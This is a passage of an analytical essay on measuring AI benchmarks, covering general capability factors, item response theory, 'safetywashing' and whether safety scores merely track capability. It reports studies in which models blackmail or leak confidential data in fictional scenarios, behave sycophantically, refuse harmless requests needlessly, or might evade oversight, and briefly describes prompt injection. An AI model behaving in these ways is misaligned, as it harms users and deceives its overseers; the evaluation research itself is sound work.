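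The general factor may also describe newer models less well than older ones. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

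Earlier studies disagreed about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they called language modeling, reasoning and comprehension, in 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that explained about two-thirds of the variance across 591 models. Kearns, who reviews both studies, points out that models with more parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, tended to score higher on the largest factor in each. The disagreement is smaller than the number of factors implies, because Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so a general factor could underlie all three.

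Kearns suspected that general capability factors were measuring model size, and built the "structured capabilities model" to test this. In it, size influences a few hidden abilities, which influence the scores, with some error. Ordinary factor models leave out size, while scaling laws predict scores directly from it. Kearns fitted the structured capabilities model to the scores of 4,395 language models on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using 19 types of task from a collection of hard reasoning problems.

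In an ordinary factor model of these data, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was illusory, a proxy for size. But the structured model both adds information about size and uses logistic curves instead of straight lines. When Kearns used the curves without size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The curves therefore seem to have split the factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

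Two of Kearns's other results also suggest that size is a partial explanation. Adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The structured model predicted scores on held-out tasks better than a PCA-based model in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and concluded that a strong general factor is real. They compared six structures for the leaderboard's six benchmarks and chose one in which every question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The general factor rose steeply with model size, and this relationship was very stable, with a reliability of 0.97 out of 1. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed with size.

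Kearns found a general factor that rises with model size, and so did Hardy and colleagues, but they disagree about what that means. Hardy and colleagues have the better case, because size may be a cause of general capability, and then we would expect the two to rise together. Children's reading ability rises with age, but it is still a real ability, and some ten-year-olds read better than others. Both studies have less evidence than their sample sizes suggest, because many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models.

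Even a real general factor may be a poor guide to which model is best. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general factor score, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### One factor can have many causes

Psychologists have argued about the meaning of such factors since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. He proposed that a general intelligence, g, accounted for these correlations. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, and lists several theories that accept g as a summary without treating it as a cause.

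The oldest of these is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory of 1916, which doesn't require a general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated, equally important skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their scores will correlate at about 0.6, and PCA will find a strong general factor.

Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

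Whether capability is deep or contingent matters for loss of control because developers do not normally set out to train models to evade oversight. If capability is deep, skill at evasion should improve along with the ECI even if nobody trains it, but if capability is contingent, that skill could lag far behind the ECI, or jump ahead when training for some other purpose happens to develop it. The correlations cannot show which is true, so an evaluator who wants to know about evasion has to test it directly.

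### More axes, and no natural unit

A single axis fails most clearly when people are among the test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A four-axis version of the ECI, which includes human scores, uses multidimensional IRT to represent both patterns. It scores each test-taker on four abilities, whose weights vary by benchmark. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests.

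This version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without further assumptions, different fitting runs produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the model's builders added two assumptions, and other assumptions might have led to different axes. The two were that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of AI models probably improves on the last.

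Another dispute concerns the distances between models. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these distances, like those between values of θ, depend on the assumed curve. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently, though the ECI correlates about 0.97 with a plain ranking.

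This objection is sound, and it undermines claims that one gain in capability was twice as large as another. It matters less for rank correlations between the ECI and a safety score, because these use only the order of the models.

The choice of benchmarks affects those comparisons more. The post points out that designers choose benchmarks that can separate current models, so the meaning of "general capability" shifts with whatever developers are working on. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Many of the benchmarks introduced around then tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The post suggests that these new tests could explain some of the apparent acceleration. If Epoch adds benchmarks to the ECI, a safety score's correlation with it could also change, even if every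 model behaves as before.

### A new test with a new name

Any test on which stronger models tend to score higher will correlate with the ECI, whatever the test is called. Suppose a model's score on a benchmark called "oversight evasion" is half its ECI plus an amount that depends on a property unrelated to capability and has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across old and new models whose ECIs have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation between the score and the ECI will be 0.89. Across similar models, whose ECIs have a standard deviation of 4, it will be only 0.37, even though the benchmark and the unrelated property are the same.

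Researchers who propose new constructs sometimes check whether they are just measuring general capability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a "creativity" factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains. The share was still 76.8% after adjusting for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The factor therefore reflects more than fluid reasoning, but fluid reasoning is only part of general capability, and the models' knowledge, size and release date could still explain much of what remains.

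Epoch AI has a partial solution for cybersecurity, where a high score may indicate danger. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes a Cyber ECI that adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and uses the same scale as the general index. A model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does better on cybersecurity tests than its general level would predict. The 5-point difference is better evidence of a particular strength in hacking than the 160 is. But Epoch scales the two indexes to rise at the same overall pace, so comparing them cannot show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general capability over the long run.

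Safety benchmarks have the same problem when evaluators run them on models of very different strength, and comparing one safety benchmark with another does not solve it. Suppose scores on two "oversight evasion" benchmarks like the one above are related only because stronger models score higher on both. The scores will still correlate at 0.80 in the wide sample, but only at 0.14 in the narrow one. The 0.80 would look like convergent evidence that both benchmarks measure the same danger.

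## What safety benchmarks share with general capability

Stronger AI models do better on some tests of safety and on some tests of danger. They give more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about which many people hold false beliefs. They also give more correct answers on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone do serious harm. An evaluator who fitted an IRT model to each test would take a high ability score as a sign of low risk on TruthfulQA and of high risk on WMDP. Yet the two sets of scores would rank the models in a similar order, because both would largely reflect general capability.

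Safety researchers usually reverse WMDP's scoring, counting wrong answers as safe, so that a high score is meant to indicate safety, as on other safety benchmarks. But a model can also score high because it lacks the knowledge being tested. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more, but we might judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do.

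Whether a correlation with capability is a fault depends on what the test is for. A test of a dangerous capability ought to correlate with general capability, because breaking into a server or copying a model's files to another machine takes skill at coding and planning, which capability benchmarks also test. A test of propensity need not, since a model's skill at mathematics doesn't determine how often it would ignore an instruction to shut down. A strong correlation could still appear, either because developers train their stronger models to behave differently or because passing the test takes skill, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

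WMDP tests only knowledge of dangerous subjects, and a model that can answer questions about cyberattacks may be unable to carry one out. Scores on tests of autonomous hacking and self-replication could correlate with general capability more or less strongly than WMDP scores do.

### The first systematic check

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure these correlations across many safety benchmarks. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce that the new model is safer.

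The study used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. It standardized each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then extracted the first principal component, which accounted for 71% of the variance. Each model's value on that component became its capability score. The study then arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant safer, and computed the rank correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores.

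Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low and used two reference points for high ones. The capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college-entrance exams, test nearly the same thing and correlate 0.815. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability benchmark.

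| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a misconception | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that graders prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
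| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text-based games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Failing questions on dangerous biology | −0.88 |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

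Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, which they could look up or estimate for 21 of the 26 models. The results were much the same, at 0.83 for TruthfulQA and −0.91 for WMDP's biology questions. Benchmarks with similar questions might correlate only because they share a format, but that cannot explain these figures, because a model's training compute doesn't depend on how a test is written.

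The table fits the distinction between capability and propensity fairly well. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize a moral consideration, and stronger models can. The sycophancy test measures whether a model tells users what they want to hear, and stronger models in this sample did so more. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring, and their robustness results show why. ANLI, a set of language puzzles chosen because earlier models got them wrong, correlated 0.82 with capability, while resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated between −0.28 and −0.43. Researchers describe both as tests of "adversarial robustness", and plausible arguments would have classified both as capability or both as propensity.

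The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. One common measure of calibration, root-mean-square calibration error, correlated only 0.20 with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, correlated 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, because it is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more decisive and accurate. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model answers questions with a right-or-wrong outcome and is always 90% confident, its second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for a perfectly calibrated model that is always 60% confident. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate model scores better even though both are equally well calibrated.

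### Negative correlations are not independence

Models' capability scores predict their sycophancy scores about as well as they predict scores on another capability benchmark. The correlation with sycophancy is −0.67, which is as large in magnitude as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, and only magnitude matters for prediction. Ren and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe the results for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low correlations and take them as signs that these benchmarks measure something other than capability. A negative correlation does rule out safetywashing, since a developer cannot improve the score just by making a model stronger.

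The low correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.6. This calculation treats the models as unrelated, but many are related, so the uncertainty is probably larger. A true correlation of 0.6 would be close to that of Chatbot Arena (0.62), which ranks models by people's votes. The high correlations are more certain. By the same calculation, TruthfulQA's 0.81 has an interval from about 0.6 to 0.9.

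Averaging benchmarks can hide their correlation with capability. Suppose an evaluator builds a "safety index" by averaging two tests with equal variance, one correlating 0.8 with capability and the other −0.8, roughly like TruthfulQA and WMDP. The index would have zero correlation with capability and pass the check in *Safetywashing*, even though capability explains 64% of the variance in each test. A composite score's low correlation with capability is therefore weak evidence that it measures something other than capability, and an evaluator has to check each test separately.

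*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a LessWrong post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), draws on their results to argue that researchers should work on the safety properties that don't improve whenever models become more capable, because the others will improve anyway. This assumes that the correlation between a safety property and capability will last as models get stronger, and that the benchmark captures the property it is named after. Both assumptions are doubtful for loss of control. A model that scores well on moral-knowledge questions may still misbehave when nobody is watching, and the benchmark would not show it.

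A commenter, shash42, argued that the correlations describe how AI has developed so far, and that newer models may be both more capable and safer simply because developers have put more safety work into them. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their models, the correlation for WMDP could switch from negative to positive. A researcher could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had more safety training.

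adamk, replying for the study, agreed with much of this. A safety benchmark's correlation depends on which capability benchmarks and which models go into the calculation, and it doesn't show that capability causes the safety score. adamk regarded the method as most informative when all the models come from the same class, trained with the same mix of techniques, and called the correlations a practical starting point. The post itself reports one shift: TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models than among stronger ones, and the post predicts that sycophancy might go the same way.

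In the same discussion, another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation ignores how much the scores differ. If every model scored between 90% and 91% on a benchmark, the scores could correlate perfectly with capability, but no developer could use them to advertise much progress. An improvement from a targeted safety technique might then stand out, as adamk conceded.

The post also excludes "diagnostic" benchmarks, which check whether a model has reached some capability threshold, and limits its advice to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. This matters for loss of control because tests of hacking or self-replication are diagnostic. A high correlation with general capability doesn't count against these tests, though it means an evaluator could have guessed most of what they show about a model from that capability.

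### What individual questions measure

A benchmark can mix questions that test reasoning with questions that test restraint, and its average score will not show the mixture. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, is a method for finding such mixtures. Ai2 collected the answers of 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six test general reasoning, and the other ten come from the suite Ai2 uses to test the safety of its Olmo 3 models.

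BenchMIRT uses multidimensional IRT, like the four-axis version of the ECI. With two abilities, the usual formula becomes

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the question's discrimination on each, and d reflects how hard the question is overall. Suppose a question has a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0.2. One more unit of θ₁ multiplies a model's odds of passing by 4.5 (e^1.5), and one more unit of θ₂ multiplies them by only 1.2. The question mainly tests the first ability, whatever the benchmark that contains it is called.

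Ai2 didn't give the software any information about which benchmarks were meant to measure safety. The software found two main dimensions, one that correlated strongly with the reasoning benchmarks and one that correlated with most of the safety benchmarks. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. The table gives the absolute value of each benchmark's correlation with each dimension.

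| Safety benchmark | With general reasoning | With safety |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, mostly reflect the safety dimension, which accounts for 81% of their variance. Reasoning accounts for about 10% (0.32 squared). For BBQ, a social-bias benchmark, reasoning accounts for 72% of the variance and the safety dimension for less than 1%. Desai and colleagues also found BBQ to be closer to reasoning than to bias.

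For WMDP the correlation with reasoning is negative, because Ai2 also counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired response. Ren and colleagues also found a negative correlation two years earlier, in a different set of models. Separating BBQ's two halves resolves the apparent conflict between the two studies on that benchmark. Among the chat models of 2024, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 0.77 on questions where the passage settles the answer and −0.37 on questions where the passage leaves it open.

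Ai2 found mixtures inside other benchmarks too. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 questions, 250 are harmless requests that test for needless refusals. These lean towards reasoning, while the rest lean towards safety. In HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics have much less to do with safety than requests for a phishing email, plausibly because a model has to know a song's lyrics to reproduce them.

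Separating the two dimensions improves predictions about single questions. BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass a question that Ai2 had held back 79% of the time, compared with 70% when assuming that a model does as well on every question as it does on the benchmark overall. But the plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by how well they would do on random held-back questions.

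This is good discriminant evidence that refusing harmful requests is not just a by-product of reasoning well. But it does not show that Ai2's "safety" dimension has much to do with loss of control. The six benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the dimension, at 0.84 or more, all consist largely of harmful requests and jailbreaks, so "tendency to refuse" would be an equally good name for it. Ai2 notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the correlations may also have changed since.

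### Shorter tests of the same thing

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter IRT model separately to six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 AI models on each. They called the resulting θ an AI model's "latent safety ability". To make safety testing more efficient, they then used the fitted questions for adaptive testing, in which an AI model's previous answers determine its next question.

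At each step the procedure picks the question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow the estimate of θ. In the two-parameter model this is a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the chance that this model passes. With a = 1.5, the information is 0.56 if the model has an even chance of passing and only 0.11 if it has a 95% chance, so a question the model will almost certainly pass is hardly worth the cost of running it.

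On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts covering 314 categories of risk, six well-chosen questions put held-out models in nearly the same order as the whole benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.91). HarmBench needed 17 of its 400 questions, though random ones worked equally well, and WMDP's biology section needed 78 of 1,273. The adaptive procedure failed on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in seven categories. It had not reached a correlation of 0.90 after 3,000 questions, while random selection reached it with about 556.

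IRT also separated models that ordinary scores bunch together. On a set of hostile conversations that Anthropic collected, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of that spread reflects real differences, since on 1,000 prompts a model that is safe 95.7% of the time fails 43 and a model that is safe 99.9% of the time fails one. But near the top, θ depends on so few failures that wrongly grading a single answer as unsafe could change which model looks safest.

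All of this concerns how faithfully a short test reproduces a long one, which is a kind of reliability. Six questions that reproduce a benchmark's ranking also reproduce the benchmark's flaws. Like others, Spagliardi and colleagues coded a correct answer on WMDP as unsafe. Given the correlations that Ren and colleagues and Ai2 found, "latent safety ability" on that benchmark must be close to general capability with its sign reversed. On HarmBench, the same phrase means a tendency to refuse. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait, since a model might resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in a document or web page the model reads. They fitted each benchmark separately, so they could not test whether the six abilities were the same.

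### Several abilities instead of one

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this with eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They estimated each model's θ on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining question.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.32, and only values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. The three-factor model was the first to meet another conventional standard of fit, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues adopted it and named its factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

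Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and models score well by answering them. Its scores had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and all three benchmarks largely measure how readily a model refuses.

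As a result, an ordinary average of the three scores is close to meaningless. Their pairwise correlations average −0.18, since two of the three pairs are negatively correlated. If an evaluator reverses OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores rise with refusal, the average correlation becomes 0.78. The reversal also makes the combined ranking easier to reproduce with 25 adaptively chosen questions, raising the correlation from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed score rewards needless refusals, and few people would call that safety. Whoever combines these benchmarks has to decide how much usefulness to give up for caution, and they can't settle that with a statistical procedure.

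The truthfulness factor, based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). The contextual harm factor, based on AdvBench and the health benchmark Health-ORSC, had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. At least one pair of benchmarks was negatively correlated for reasons other than needless refusal. Models that refused more of the harmful requests written in unusual styles in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) did worse on TruthfulQA (−0.56).

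The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for any exact number. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted IRT directly to 5,055 questions, using different numbers of dimensions, and checked how well each version predicted the answers of AI models left out of the fitting. A second dimension improved the predictions greatly, a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth added little. Two dimensions scored best on one criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The researchers say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three.

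The third factor is also doubtful because the three groups of benchmarks match the three ways of grading answers. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use an AI model as the judge. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which make up the contextual harm factor, are the only two graded by a program that searches for set phrases. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer use smaller automatic scorers. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format can make benchmarks agree, so the contextual harm factor could partly reflect phrase-matching. AdvBench's place in that group is also suspicious, because its plainly harmful requests resemble HarmBench's more than they resemble questions about health. Grading cannot explain the refusal factor in the same way, since a judge that labeled too many answers as refusals would produce the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard only if its errors differed from model to model.

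Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not present their factors as validated constructs. They say that anyone basing a consequential safety claim on these factors needs convergent and predictive evidence, and that reproducing a benchmark with fewer questions does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

The choice of benchmarks limits what the study can show about loss of control more than the number of factors does. None of the eight benchmarks measures scheming, sabotage or autonomous replication. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other three test needless refusals, answers to health questions and truthfulness. None measures general capability either, so the study cannot show how much each factor reflects capability. Truthfulness may mostly reflect capability, since *Safetywashing* reports a correlation of 0.81 between TruthfulQA scores and capability.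 The study is strong evidence that "safety ability" is made up of several factors, but it provides no evidence that any of them measures loss-of-control risk.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81%, test only for known kinds of failure with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for behavior that nobody anticipated.

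### Tests of agents

Benchmarks in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps are closer to the situations in which a loss of control could happen. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety benchmarks of this kind on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It measured capability by the average score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, a narrower measure than an index such as Epoch AI's.

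R-Judge, one of the four, shows how much a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on the metric. A model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Scores on the benchmark's official metric, F1, correlated 0.76 with MMLU. Wang and colleagues also used the same answers to compute specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels as safe, and it correlated only 0.16 with MMLU.

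F1 has a worse defect because it gives no direct credit for labeling a harmless record safe. A program that labels every record unsafe therefore scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Small samples can also make unrelated scores look correlated. Wang and colleagues' first seven models seemed to show a trade-off between specificity on R-Judge and refusal to carry out harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 in the first nine models to 0.16 in 20. Correlations from a safety leaderboard with only eight or ten models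 can mislead in the same way.

The comparison closest to loss of control used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Across 21 models, knowledge correlated −0.44 with avoiding such behavior, so the more capable models apparently misbehaved somewhat more. Knowledge also correlated 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks.

The second half of that result is fragile. With 21 models, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.44 is about −0.73 to −0.01. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the sample to 40 models, including most of the original ones, the correlation shrank to −0.16, with an interval that includes zero. On present evidence, a model's general capability is a weak predictor of whether it will blackmail or leak in these scenarios. We would expect this if the scenarios measure a propensity, but a noisy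 test would give the same result, because random error also weakens correlations.

Newer models differ by far more than noise alone could explain. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests ten frontier models for similar misbehavior in 35 scenarios, reports average misbehavior rates of 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% for the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Grok 4.20 averaged 36%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was near zero in every condition. The two Gemini models differ by 7 points, while models from different developers differ by as much as 60. This pattern is hard to explain by capability, since all the developers were competing at the frontier, and easier to explain by how each developer trains its models. But ten models from a few companies are too few to estimate either effect well.

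Some recent models never misbehave on such tests, so their scores don't vary and can't be correlated with anything. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict their own behavior, dropped several models from its analysis for this reason. On a test of blackmail, leaking and lethal actions, the small GPT-5.4-nano received the same perfect score as the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the three misbehaved in any of the 24 conditions, with 20 attempts at each.

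With zero failures in 480 attempts, the models' average failure rate in those conditions is unlikely to be above about 0.6%. We can't tell from this result which model has the lowest rate, even with an IRT model, or how any of them would behave in untested conditions. To learn whether capability and misconduct are still correlated at the frontier, evaluators will need scenarios in which at least some of the strongest models fail.

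## Separating safety-relevant differences from general capability

Safety scores overlap so much with capability scores that a raw safety score can't show which of two models is less likely to escape control. An evaluator can try to remove the overlap in at least four ways: subtract capability statistically, give capability a separate dimension in the IRT model, test several traits by several methods, or compare equally capable models. Any of these methods can make models appear to differ in safety when they don't.

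### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would agree among models of the same capability. Suppose an evaluator has three numbers for each model: a safety score S, an outcome Y (how well the model behaved in a later trial), and a capability score C. The evaluator uses a straight line to predict S from C and keeps each model's residual, the amount by which it beats or misses the prediction. The evaluator then does the same for Y. The partial correlation is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, and three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it:

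r(S,Y given C) = (r_SY − r_SC × r_YC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_YC²)).

Suppose S and Y correlate 0.60, S and C correlate 0.80, and Y and C correlate 0.70. If capability (C) were the only link between S and Y, they would correlate 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The numerator of the partial correlation is the difference, 0.04, and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.51), or 0.43. The partial correlation is therefore 0.09, so nearly all of the original 0.60 came from capability.

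This assumes that C measures capability perfectly. Suppose instead that C has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that real differences in capability account for 80% of the variance in its scores and random error accounts for the rest. Random error weakens correlations (statisticians call this attenuation). Both of C's correlations are multiplied by √0.8, or about 0.89, so the evaluator observes 0.72 instead of 0.80 and 0.63 instead of 0.70. The correlation between S and Y is still 0.60. The partial correlation rises to 0.28, even though the models haven't changed, because the evaluator has subtracted only part of their capability and the rest looks like a safety signal. Even if S were linked to Y only through capability, the partial correlation would be 0.21.

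Testing more models doesn't correct the estimate and makes the evaluator more confident in it. With 200 models, the 95% interval around 0.28 would run from about 0.15 to 0.40, which excludes the true value of 0.09.

The evaluator can correct for attenuation by dividing each of C's observed correlations by the square root of C's reliability, but the result depends heavily on the assumed reliability. In this example, assuming 0.8 recovers the true value of 0.09, while assuming 0.9 gives 0.21 and assuming 0.7 gives −0.12. An evaluator who knows the reliability only to within 0.1 can't tell whether the safety score predicts good conduct, bad conduct or neither once capability is accounted for.

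Measuring capability more accurately in the first place is better. Kearns points out that combining many benchmarks should improve an estimate even if each has its own problems, because of the law of large numbers. Five tests with unrelated errors, each with a reliability of 0.8, have a combined reliability of about 0.95. Using all five would lower the partial correlation from 0.28 to 0.15. But averaging can't remove errors that the tests share, such as those from a developer training a model on material resembling all of them.

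A capability index can also measure the wrong capability precisely. Suppose evading supervision depends on skill at operating computers, and a perfectly repeatable index correlates 0.89 with that skill. If the rest of the index's variation is unrelated to safety or conduct, controlling for the index is no better than controlling for a measure of the skill with a reliability of 0.8.

A straight line can also make the strongest models seem to do worse than expected. On a test where most strong models score close to 100%, a line fitted to all the models will predict scores above 100% for the strongest ones. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each value of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). An evaluator who had such a curve for a safety benchmark could calculate the residuals from it instead.

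### A general dimension and narrower ones

Partial correlation uses the overall safety score, even if that score mixes questions that test reasoning with questions that test restraint. Multidimensional IRT, the method used in BenchMIRT, analyzes the answers to individual questions instead.

However, the answers alone don't fix the directions of the axes. For example, a reasoning question might have discriminations of 1 on the first ability and 0 on the second, and a safety question might have discriminations of 0.6 and 0.8. Model A's abilities are 2 and 0, and model B's are 1 and 0.5. If both questions have d = 0 in the two-ability formula, A passes the reasoning question 88% of the time and the safety question 77% of the time, while B passes each question 73% of the time.

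Now rotate the axes so that the first one lines up with the safety question, and reverse the direction of the other. The safety question's discriminations become 1 and 0, and the reasoning question's become 0.6 and 0.8. The models' abilities change as well:

| What defines the first axis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning question | 2 on reasoning, 0 on safety | 1 on reasoning, 0.5 on safety |
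| The safety question | 1.2 on safety, 1.6 on the other axis | 1.0 on safety, 0.5 on the other axis |

All four predicted probabilities are unchanged, but A is now ahead on safety instead of B. More answers to these questions couldn't show which version is right, because both versions predict the same answers. The ranking changes because the first safety axis measures how safe a model is relative to what its reasoning ability would suggest, while the second measures how often it passes the safety question, for whatever reason.

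A bifactor model prevents this rotation by restricting the discriminations. Each question depends on one general ability and on exactly one narrower ability, which it shares with the other questions in its group:

P(pass) = σ(a_g θ_g + a_s θ_s − d).

Here θ_g is the general ability, θ_s is the narrower one, and the statistical model treats the two as uncorrelated. A mathematics question has zero discrimination on the safety group's θ_s, so the software can't rotate that axis towards mathematics. Hardy and colleagues chose this structure for the OpenLLM Leaderboard.

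As with a single θ, what the general ability θ_g measures depends on the mix of questions. If most questions in the table are refusal questions, θ_g would probably measure a tendency to refuse. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the capability questions no narrower ability of their own, so that they alone define θ_g. The safety group's θ_s then represents what the safety questions have in common beyond capability.

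Even with such restrictions, real data may not determine the axes. In four of the ten final runs of the four-axis version of the ECI, the human test-takers and some older models had different positions on the agentic axis than in the other six. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well. The model's builders also tried a formula in which success requires every relevant ability at once, so a strong ability can't make up for a weak one, but the fit didn't converge. That formula would suit loss of control better, since loss of control also requires several things together.

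Even if the fit is good and the axes are stable, θ_s may not measure safety, because it captures anything besides general capability that makes scores on the safety questions correlate. Refusal style is an obvious candidate, as it was for Ai2's "safety" dimension. An evaluator can check for this by adding harmless requests that look harmful and counting an answer as a pass. If models with a high θ_s fail these questions more often than other models do, θ_s at least partly measures how readily a model refuses.

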